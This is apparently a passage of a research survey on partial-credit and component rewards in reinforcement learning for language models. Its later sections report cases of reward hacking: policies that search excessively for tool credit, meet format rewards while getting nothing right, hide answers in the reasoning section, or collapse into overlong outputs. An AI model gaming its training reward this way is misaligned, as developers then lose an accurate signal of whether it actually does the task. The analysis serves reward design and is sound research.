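A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as a "may treat" link from a drug to a disease. Answering some questions requires following a chain of these links. If developers generate a question from a known chain, they also have a reference for each step of the reasoning.

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, applied this idea to multiple-choice questions in medicine. Their reward compares the words in the policy's reasoning with the words that name the entities on the path. If *c* is the share of path words that appear, the path reward is

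$$R_{\text{path}} = \min\left(1.2\,c + 0.3 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{at least two path words appear}],\ 1.5\right)$$

A penalty for repetition can reduce the path reward. A right answer adds 0.1 and a wrong one subtracts 1. The table applies the formula to a path with four words, without the repetition penalty. The last column shows the effect of a gate that gives the path reward only for right answers.

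| Response | Path words mentioned | Reward | Reward with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Right answer | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Unless the path reward is gated on a correct final answer, a wrong answer that names everything on the path scores higher than a right answer reached another way. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) and *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) both use such a gate. As with other gates on the final answer, the path reward then can't help with questions that every rollout gets wrong.

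The rule also doesn't check the steps. It ignores the relations and their order, so "this drug treats the disease" and "this drug doesn't treat the disease" earn the same credit. Some path words may already appear in the question. GRPO then applies a single advantage to the whole response, so no link of the chain gets its own credit.

The path may not even be the right line of reasoning. In one of Kansal and Jha's sample questions, a 17-year-old has a bone cancer and the doctor is considering a treatment to rebuild muscle. The reference path passes through brain tumors and the drug hydroxycarbamide before it reaches an anabolic steroid that is unsafe in pregnancy. The trained model answered correctly by considering the patient's age and the risk of birth defects, without mentioning brain tumors or hydroxycarbamide. It would receive less than full credit for this more direct argument.

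Kansal and Jha first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate worked answers, after which it scored 70.86 percent on 3,675 test questions. They then applied GRPO with different rewards.

| Reward | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.1 if right, −1 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 79.46 | 79.54 |
| Answer and path | 68.03 | 82.20 |

The path reward raised accuracy by 2.7 points, or 98 questions, in the right-hand column but lowered it by 11 points in the left-hand column. Kansal and Jha attribute the difference to the stronger penalty for wrong answers. But GRPO compares rollouts with each other, so only the gap between a right and a wrong answer should matter, and that gap is 1 in one column and 1.1 in the other. They also sampled only two rollouts per prompt, so normalization leaves little more than which one scored higher. The two versions should therefore train almost identically,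 as they did without the path reward. Either another setting changed, or results can vary between training runs by much more than the 2.7-point gain.

When the policy hadn't first imitated worked answers, adding the path reward gave lower scores than rewarding the answer alone at all three training set sizes. The lowest score after imitation, 55.21 percent, came from a reward that also scored resemblance to an expert's reasoning and superficial signs of order, such as numbered lists and the word "therefore".

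A 14-billion-parameter model reached 83.62 percent with the path reward, compared with 75.95 percent for imitation alone. It had trained on paths of up to three links, but its lead was largest, at 11.1 points, on questions that needed five links. Kansal and Jha didn't train this model with a reward for the answer alone, so how much the path reward contributed is unknown. On the smaller model, rewarding the answer alone accounted for about three quarters of the gain over imitation.

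Ordinary questions aren't labeled with a path through the graph, and several paths may lead to the right answer, some by coincidence. *Reward on Path* (2026) therefore trains a network to score paths, using only the known answers. An existing system had learned to treat all shortest paths as equally good. Training it on the highest-scoring path instead improved its F1 by 5.4 and 4.1 points on two question sets. The facts in the graph were already checkable, but choosing the relevant ones required a learned reward model.

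### Essays, research and long software tasks

A program can split an essay into paragraphs and trace each one to its tokens, but it has no reference for what each paragraph should contain. Good essays on the same question can share almost nothing, and an essay can argue poorly even if each paragraph is good on its own. The program can still check things like length, headings and citation format, but these cover only form. In open research, no reference answer exists until someone has done the work, and a failed experiment may be the most useful step. If the result is a formal proof, Lean can check it, but Lean can't check whether an unfinished attempt is on the right track.

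Long software tasks have only some of the structure that can supply reward. A coding agent may take dozens of steps to fix a bug, reading files, editing them and running commands. Each step is separate, and the project's tests check the final result. But nothing shows whether opening a particular file at step 5 was a good idea, and many sequences of steps lead to a working fix.

*FLARE* (2026) uses a learned judge to fill this gap. A 4-billion-parameter language model reads the task and the agent's work so far, then rates the latest step as safe, trivially wrong or critically wrong. It also picks the type of error from a fixed list of 16 and explains the error.

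The judge's training data comes from failed and successful attempts. For failed attempts, a diagnostic system compares the agent's changes with the reference fix and the failed tests, then works backward to the step where the mistake began. For successful attempts, the system inserts an error and reruns the task from that point to see how often the agent recovers. The judge learns to make the same ratings without seeing the reference fix or the later steps. The reference fix still contributes to the reward, but through a trained network instead of a direct comparison.

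During reinforcement learning, safe steps earn positive scores and faulty ones negative scores. Their size depends on how often attempts with that rating or type of error ended in failure. Later steps and recurring errors weigh more, and frequently repeated actions weigh less. For an attempt with *T* steps, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + \mathbf{1}[\text{all tests pass}]$$

Failed attempts can differ in reward, but GRPO turns each attempt's reward into a single advantage for all its steps, so a sound early step in a bad attempt is penalized along with the rest.

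The comparison used the same starting model, training tasks and number of rollouts for both rewards. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Outcome reward | Outcome and step scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.40 | 60.20 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 27.63 | 31.60 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 42.00 | 44.67 |
| SWE-Compass | 24.05 | 28.50 |
| Average | 37.77 | 41.24 |

The average gain is 3.5 points, or 9 percent in relative terms. A gain on all four benchmarks is more convincing than a gain on one, though each figure is a single score without error bars. The evaluation also lacks a comparison with a rule-based partial reward, such as the share of tests passed.

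The judge is much less reliable than a parser or a proof checker. Three software engineers and GPT-5 audited 608 of its ratings and found that 6 percent had the wrong severity, as did 9 percent of the ratings that called a step critical. When the scores were averaged over each attempt, a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one in 76 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The judge may also miss mistakes outside the 16 listed types.

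## When credit for parts slows learning or is exploited

A developer who adds rewards for parts changes the quantity that training maximizes, so the best policy may change too. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions avoid this. Let the state *s* be the prompt plus everything the policy has written so far. The developer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), which is any number that depends only on the state, such as the count of correct parts so far. A step from state *s* to state *s′* then earns the extra reward

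$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. This method is called *potential-based shaping*. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over T steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The end state has a potential of 0, so the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. With discounting, the terms cancel in the same way. Every output for a prompt gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of addition guarantees this in every environment.

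### Why component rewards lack this guarantee

Suppose the potential is the number of correct parts, and a policy answers the request for Friday's weather in Oslo with the right tool, the right city and the wrong date. The tool name and the city each get a shaping reward of +1. The date is the last step, and the potential drops from 2 to 0 when the call ends, so that step gets −2. A fully correct call gets the same three shaping rewards. In both cases, the final −2 cancels the credit for the earlier parts.

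The component rewards in use don't take back credit for correct parts when another part is wrong. A tool call with the wrong date keeps its credit for the right tool and city, so it scores higher than a call with nothing right. This can change which policy is best, as when SAPO's level rewards favor a popular group of products over the single most likely item.

In GRPO, developers can't get both the guarantee and the benefit of partial credit. If each rollout has one total reward, shaping adds the same constant to every rollout in the group, and subtracting the mean removes it. A group of failures still gives no training signal. If each step instead counts all later rewards, the shaping terms from that step onward add up to minus the potential before the step. The policy's choice at that step can't affect this number, so it acts as a baseline that can reduce noise but doesn't change the average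 direction of the update. Shaping is more useful for methods that learn value estimates, and Shang and colleagues note that earlier proofs of faster learning mostly concern those methods or simplified algorithms.

The guarantee also covers only where training should end up. Zheng and colleagues' proof about SAPO's best policies likewise doesn't show that training will reach one of them in a reasonable time.

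### Stalling on a partly right answer

Shang and colleagues prove that it may not. In their simplified model, the policy chooses from a fixed list of outputs. Each output has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The push on an output's score is again its advantage times its current probability.

In one simulation, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and three bad ones earn −1. The table shows the pushes at the start of training, first with these rewards and then with the mediocre output's reward lowered to −1.

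| Output | Starting probability | Reward | Advantage | Push | Reward without partial credit | Advantage | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +1.0 | +0.050 | 1 | +1.9 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.400 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.050 |
| Each bad one | 0.15 | −1 | −1.0 | −0.150 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.015 |

With partial credit, the mediocre output's score rises eight times as fast as the best output's. Probabilities must sum to 1, so an output gains probability only if its score rises faster than the probability-weighted average score. Here that average rises by 0.135 and the best output's score by only 0.05, so the best output becomes less likely even though it has the highest reward and a positive advantage. Without partial credit, the weighted average falls slightly and the best output gains probability from the start.

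The mediocre output is better than average until the three bad ones together are less than a ninth as likely as the best one. By then, the best output may be very rare. Once the bad outputs are gone, the best output's probability grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of that probability, so a policy that gives it half the probability improves a quarter as fast.

Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough, though the relative delay they prove is more modest. If the best output starts with probability *p*, training takes at most on the order of 1/*p* without partial credit and at least on the order of 1/*p*^(14/13) with it. Ignoring constants, the second figure is about three times the first when *p* is one in a million. The actual delay can be longer because the second figure is only a lower bound.

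The basic model treats all outputs as unrelated, but structured answers can share parts. The glass funnel (94, 93, 171) shares two codes with the filter funnel (94, 93, 57) that the customer bought, so training that reinforces one also reinforces most of the other. Shang and colleagues extended the model to outputs with common features. Attraction to a mediocre output doesn't necessarily block progress if that output resembles the best one, but if their features conflict, the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach the best output. Partial credit is therefore safer for answers that share tokens with the right answer than for answers that succeed in an unrelated way.

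### Two constraints, one easier than the other

Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on language models. They added the same two instructions, such as to start the response with a verb, to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and 96 rollouts per prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed, and the other gave 1 only if it followed both.

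To compare these rewards, suppose the policy follows the easy instruction 60 percent of the time and the hard one 5 percent of the time, independently. The table shows the share of each kind of response multiplied by its advantage, before GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation.

| The response follows | Share | Advantage, 0.5 each | Share × advantage | Advantage, both or nothing | Share × advantage |
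|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both instructions | 3% | +0.675 | +0.020 | +0.97 | +0.029 |
| only the easy one | 57% | +0.175 | +0.100 | −0.03 | −0.017 |
| only the hard one | 2% | +0.175 | +0.004 | −0.03 | −0.001 |
| neither | 38% | −0.325 | −0.124 | −0.03 | −0.011 |

The total push toward an instruction is the sum of the rows in which a response follows it. With partial credit, the push is 0.120 toward the easy instruction and 0.024 toward the hard one. With the binary reward, it is 0.012 toward the easy one and 0.029 toward the hard one. The binary reward pushes more toward the hard instruction because responses that follow only one instruction get no reward. Of all responses, 60 percent follow the easy instruction and 57 percent follow only that one, while 5 percent follow the hard instruction and 2 percent follow only that one.

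This advantage depends on sampling some responses that follow both instructions. If 3 percent of responses do, a group of 96 rollouts has none about 5 percent of the time, and a group of 16 has none 61 percent of the time. Shang and colleagues' large groups therefore favor the binary reward, and their result may not carry over to the groups of 4 or 16 rollouts common in the tool-call and recommendation studies.

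When the policy started out much better at one instruction than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while with the binary reward it could learn both. When it initially followed both about equally often, either reward tended to work well. Models from the Llama and OLMo families showed the same pattern.

The binary reward was less reliable, though. In the main comparison, the policy trained with it learned both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Even runs with the same random seed could end differently, because tiny differences in GPU calculations changed which responses the policy sampled. For some other pairs of instructions, the policy learned both quickly with partial credit despite a large initial gap, while the binary reward sometimes failed, often because almost no early response followed both instructions. The starting probabilities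 can therefore warn of a problem, but they don't determine the outcome.

Zhang and colleagues attribute Tool-N1's results to reward hacking, but stalling could also explain them, because a policy gets the function name right far more often than the whole call. One way to combine the two rewards is to start with partial credit and switch to the binary reward once the policy sometimes succeeds. Shang and colleagues cite a study in which this worked better than using the binary reward throughout, on tasks where the policy almost never succeeded at first. Li and colleagues saw no benefit from a similar switch on programming tasks, where the number of tests passed was a poor guide to how close a program was to correct.

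### When credit reaches too few steps

Each response in that experiment had a single reward. When an agent works through many turns, developers also have to decide which turns get credit. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a shop's database.

For each random seed, they collected one batch of attempts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They then trained separate copies of the model on this batch for one policy update each, varying only how they rewarded the attempts. The score in the table is the average share of required database changes that the agent got right on 19 other tasks.

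| Reward | Turns that get credit | Score | Change from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | | 0.522 | |
| 1 for success, 0 for failure | all | 0.484 | −0.038 |
| Share of required changes made | all, equally | 0.563 | +0.041 |
| Same, rounded to 0, ½ or 1 | all, equally | 0.560 | +0.038 |
| Share of required changes made | turns that made the changes | 0.510 | −0.012 |
| Same | random turns | 0.513 | −0.016 |

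These are averages over five seeds, except that random turns had four, which is why that row's change doesn't match its score exactly.

Partial credit for the result clearly helped when every turn received it. Three levels of reward worked almost as well as a continuous scale, so the benefit came mainly from getting some signal from groups in which every attempt failed. Giving the credit only to turns that made measurable progress removed the benefit and worked no better than giving it to random turns.

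Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the database check, which detects only changes to the database. In 98 percent of the attempts, all the measured progress came in a single turn, usually the final edit. But a successful attempt needed five to eight tool calls, most of them lookups. To exchange a product, for example, the agent first has to find the customer, the order and the replacement. The per-turn reward gave these lookups no credit.

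The two versions also differed in the amount of credit they gave. The equal version gave every turn the attempt's full advantage, while the per-turn version divided one advantage among the turns. Limits on gradient size evened out the updates, but Zhou and colleagues also ran a test that kept the total credit the same. It used ToolACE-2-8B, a Llama-based model specialized for tool calls, on BFCL's longer conversations, with 20 seeds. The table shows success rates relative to spreading one advantage evenly over all turns.

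| How the credit is spread | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|
| All on one turn | −0.048 |
| On the steps the checker can detect, about three | −0.017 |
| On the same number of random turns | −0.003 |
| On all tool calls, about five or six | +0.010 |
| Full advantage on every turn, so more credit in total | +0.033 |

Performance improved as credit reached more of the necessary calls. The last row shows that the amount of credit also matters, so the number of turns that received credit explains only part of ordinary GRPO's advantage over per-turn credit.

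Zhou and colleagues' result is better evidence against rewarding only the steps a checker happens to detect than against the methods they say it challenges, which try to credit the turns that mattered. The lookups are as responsible for a correct exchange as the final edit, but the per-turn reward missed them. SAPO checks each code separately, so no code goes without credit, though it has no separate check for the reasoning before the codes.

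To find out when per-turn credit should work better than equal credit, Zhou and colleagues simulated a task in which each step counted only if all the earlier necessary steps were right. Credit for detected steps did better only when the checker could detect about 80 percent of the necessary steps. They estimated that share at about 15 percent for τ²-bench and 40 percent for BFCL. Item codes and fully checked tool calls should be above the threshold, but the threshold comes from a simulation. When they added labels for the right lookups to the training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, credit for particular steps still did no better than equal credit. SAPO's separate level advantages also made a clear difference in only one of three product categories.

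Crediting each turn with all the progress made from that turn onward keeps step rewards without missing the lookups, because a lookup then gets part of the credit for the edit it makes possible. In a five-seed test on the 8-billion-parameter model, this method scored highest of eight versions. It scored 4.5 percentage points above crediting detected steps alone and 2.5 points above spreading the credit evenly, though the 2.5-point difference could be chance. *DeepSeekMath* assigned its step rewards this way, but SAPO does not.

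All results on real models come from a single policy update, so they don't show how the rewards compare over a full training run. The measurements were also noisy. When Zhou and colleagues retested four of the trained models, the scores changed by −0.042 to +0.159, often more than the difference in scores between rewards. They therefore compared versions only within the same evaluation batch, which cancels some of this noise.

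### Points for looking like a physics solution

Partial credit can also reward features that have little to do with being right. Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve physics problems with diagrams, using 16 rollouts per prompt and a close relative of GRPO. The binary reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The alternative adds four more terms and limits the total to the range from −1 to 1:

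$$R = \text{clip}(r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{units}} + r_{\text{symbols}} + r_{\text{conservation}},\ -1,\ 1)$$

A response earns 1 for a correct answer, 0.10 for a boxed answer, 0.15 for recognizable units, and 0.20 for a fraction that algebra software can read. It loses 0.25 for breaking a conservation law, on problems that have the data to check it.

Because of the upper limit, a correct answer usually earns 1 with or without the extra terms, so these terms mostly rank the wrong answers. Yang illustrates this with eight rollouts for a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons. Four are correct, and the table shows the other four, with advantages calculated from the rewards in the example.

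| Rollout | Presentation | Five-part reward | Advantage | Advantage, binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct answers | varies | 1 | +0.96 | +1 |
| 42.0 | units and a fraction | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1 |
| 42.0 | a fraction, no units | 0.30 | −0.83 | −1 |
| 19.8 | units, no fraction | 0.25 | −0.96 | −1 |
| No final answer | rambling | 0 | −1.59 | −1 |

The answer 19.8 is nearly right, but its penalty is about twice that of a neatly presented 42.0. If the group contained only the four wrong rollouts, the neat 42.0 would get an advantage of +1.23, and training would make it more likely. Under the binary reward, that group would have no effect. Yang found that the extra terms reordered 14.3 percent of the rollout pairs within groups, and in 87 percent of those reordered pairs, both answers were wrong.

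The next table gives the percentage of problems solved after 60 training steps with the same seed. The last column is the standard deviation across three seeds for the binary reward.

| Test | Before training | Binary | Five-part | Variation between binary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 | 6.4 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 3.6 |
| OlympiadBench physics | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 | 1.5 |
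| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 | 1.7 |

The differences on the last two tests are several times the variation between runs with the binary reward, which makes them more convincing than the gap on PhysReason. That gap is larger, but much of it could come from the seed. The five-part reward was run only once, and it did better than the binary reward on two multiple-choice tests, by at most 0.6 points.

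This is weaker evidence against partial credit in general than it may seem. Yang's extra terms aren't parts of the answer, and a solution can satisfy all of them without any correct physics. An overlap score for tool arguments, by contrast, increases only when more of the call is right. Yang also didn't remove the terms one at a time, so one badly chosen term could be the cause.

### Too many searches and points for wrong answers

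In Yang's experiment, the policy may simply have learned less. In other cases, researchers saw the policy collect the extra reward through unwanted behavior. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide which of two long answers is better. The model could search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before giving its verdict. The policy here is therefore itself a judge of other models' answers, although its own reward comes from known labels. That reward is

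$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{right verdict}] \cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

A right verdict earns 1, and choosing the right search tools adds 0.5. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however well the model searched.

When Hu and colleagues removed the condition and gave tool credit even for wrong verdicts, the model searched excessively, both during training and afterward. They attribute this to the strong reward for correct tool use without a correct judgment. Without any tool credit, the model avoided searching, wrote shorter responses and became noticeably less accurate. With the condition in place, doubling the weight of the tool credit made no significant difference. The condition mattered more than the weight, as in TRUST-SQL, where credit for choosing columns lengthened exploration when it didn't depend on the query's result.

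This task suits a gated reward unusually well. A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so even at the start of training, only about 3 percent of groups of five would contain no right verdict. On tasks where success is rare, requiring a right verdict in the group would withhold the tool credit from most groups.

Verma (2026) describes a simpler version of the problem in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. If a policy can't yet solve a task but can easily put an answer in the required box, a separate format reward may reach its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. Multiplying the format score by correctness, instead of adding it, fixes this, but also removes the early help for a policy whose outputs a parser can't read. Format rewards helped Ahmadi and colleagues' smaller model in that situation.

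Verma tested a more elaborate reward on a search agent. It added an F1 score, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference, to a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages. It subtracted penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed calls.

| Training step | Training reward | Exact answers on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | 26.8% |
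| 1,000 | about 0.50 | 19.9% |
| 1,302 | collapse | poor |

At step 1,000, the agent made about one search per question, and its grounding score was about 88 percent. Both measures looked good, but the agent answered fewer questions correctly than before. At step 1,302, its outputs grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but this collapse recurred at step 1,416, which suggested that the reward was the cause.

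Verma's remedy multiplies the extra terms by a gate that depends on the F1 score *f*:

$$R = f + f\,\sigma(f)\,\big(w_g\,g - w_c\,c - w_d\,d - w_a\,a\big)$$

Here *g* is the grounding score, *c*, *d* and *a* are the penalties for cost, duplicate searches and malformed calls, each *w* is a weight, and σ is the logistic function. The multiplier *f*σ(*f*) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A partly correct answer therefore earns some credit for good searching, which it would not under a strict yes-or-no condition. Verma reports that the gate stopped the exploitation.

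If nearly every answer has an F1 of zero, the extra terms have no effect under the gate, so Verma recommends imitation training or partial credit before adding it. The gate also cancels the penalties when the answer is wrong, so a failed attempt with twenty searches earns the same reward as one with a single search.

When Verma removed all the extra terms and used only the F1 reward, the run also collapsed into repeated tool calls, and Verma stopped it around step 600. An agent can therefore search too much either because the reward gives credit for searches or because it doesn't penalize them. These are single runs by one practitioner, and the tests that removed one extra term at a time were incomplete, so the results don't show which terms the agent needed.

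### Written rules and learned judges as targets

A policy can exploit both written rules and learned judges, but errors in written rules are easier to find and fix. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) argue for rules because developers can see immediately why an output received a penalty. Anyone can also test a formula before training. For example, a short calculation shows that ToolRL's published reward gives the same score to the wrong tool with the right arguments as to the right tool with one wrong value. Developers can also try examples on a neural network, but its score for one answer does little to predict its score for another.

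Rules also give the same result every time. Yang shows how much scores can depend on the choice of a learned judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the physics answers by comparing each one with a reference solution. When Yang replaced it with an open model, Qwen3 32B, using the same instructions, some scores rose by up to 37 percentage points. The ranking of two models on PhysReason reversed, although the trained model still beat its starting point on every test that Yang could rescore. Yang used these judges only for evaluation, but if a developer used one as the reward, replacing it later would also change the training target.

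A fixed learned judge can also become less reliable during training, because the policy moves toward outputs unlike those the judge was trained on. This may be why training collapsed so quickly with the human-labelled reward model that Gadetsky and colleagues tested. A parser applies set rules, so its result doesn't depend on whether an output resembles earlier ones.

But a rule covers only what its author wrote down. Tarek and Beheshti worked on multiple-choice medical questions, where earlier training had rewarded a correct answer in a specified format. Models had learned to state the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, or to put their reasoning outside that section. Nothing in the original reward discouraged this. Tarek and Beheshti's new reward is

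$$R = w_b R_{\text{binary}} - w_a P_{\text{answer}} - w_s P_{\text{structure}}$$

The structure penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section. The answer penalty uses a pretrained network to measure how similar the reasoning is in meaning to a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is". This second "rule" therefore relies on a learned model, and a policy might avoid the penalty by surrounding the answer with filler.

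Their binary reward also omits a case. It gives +1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The printed formula doesn't cover a right answer in the wrong format, which a model may produce if it hides its answer in the reasoning section. Because the rule is written down, people can spot and fix the gap, but the policy may learn to exploit it first.

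Some of the most damaging errors are in the code that extracts the answer. In one of Verma's evaluations, the length limit cut off the model's responses before the final answer, so a backup rule took another number from the reasoning. This made a capable model look broken. With a longer limit and a parser that accepted only boxed answers, the trained model scored 90.5 percent and the untrained one 89.5 percent. Used as a reward, the faulty parser would have trained the policy to put the right number wherever the backup rule would extract it. It would also have made the same mistake every time, so consistent scoring would have been no protection unless someone inspected the outputs.

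The case for learned judges is that many important qualities have no written test. Hu and colleagues built their judge for long answers in medicine and science, which no parser or schema could compare because someone has to look up the facts and weigh them. On their own test sets, the judge chose the better answer 91 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the best commercial model with search tools. On two outside benchmarks, it scored 79 and 78 percent. The 91 percent figure overstates how well the judge works in general, because the test pairs came from the same process as the training data. In each pair, one answer came from a model that had the source document and the other from the same model without it. A judge could learn to recognize that difference and still miss other kinds of error.

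The combined effect of a reward's terms can be hard to predict even when each term is simple, as in Yang's and Verma's rewards. Yang had to count reordered pairs to see which answers the extra terms affected, and Verma noticed the exploitation only by testing the agent on separate questions. Whether a reward is written or learned, developers need a measure of success that the policy isn't training on. If that measure falls while the reward rises, a written reward at least lets them find the term responsible.
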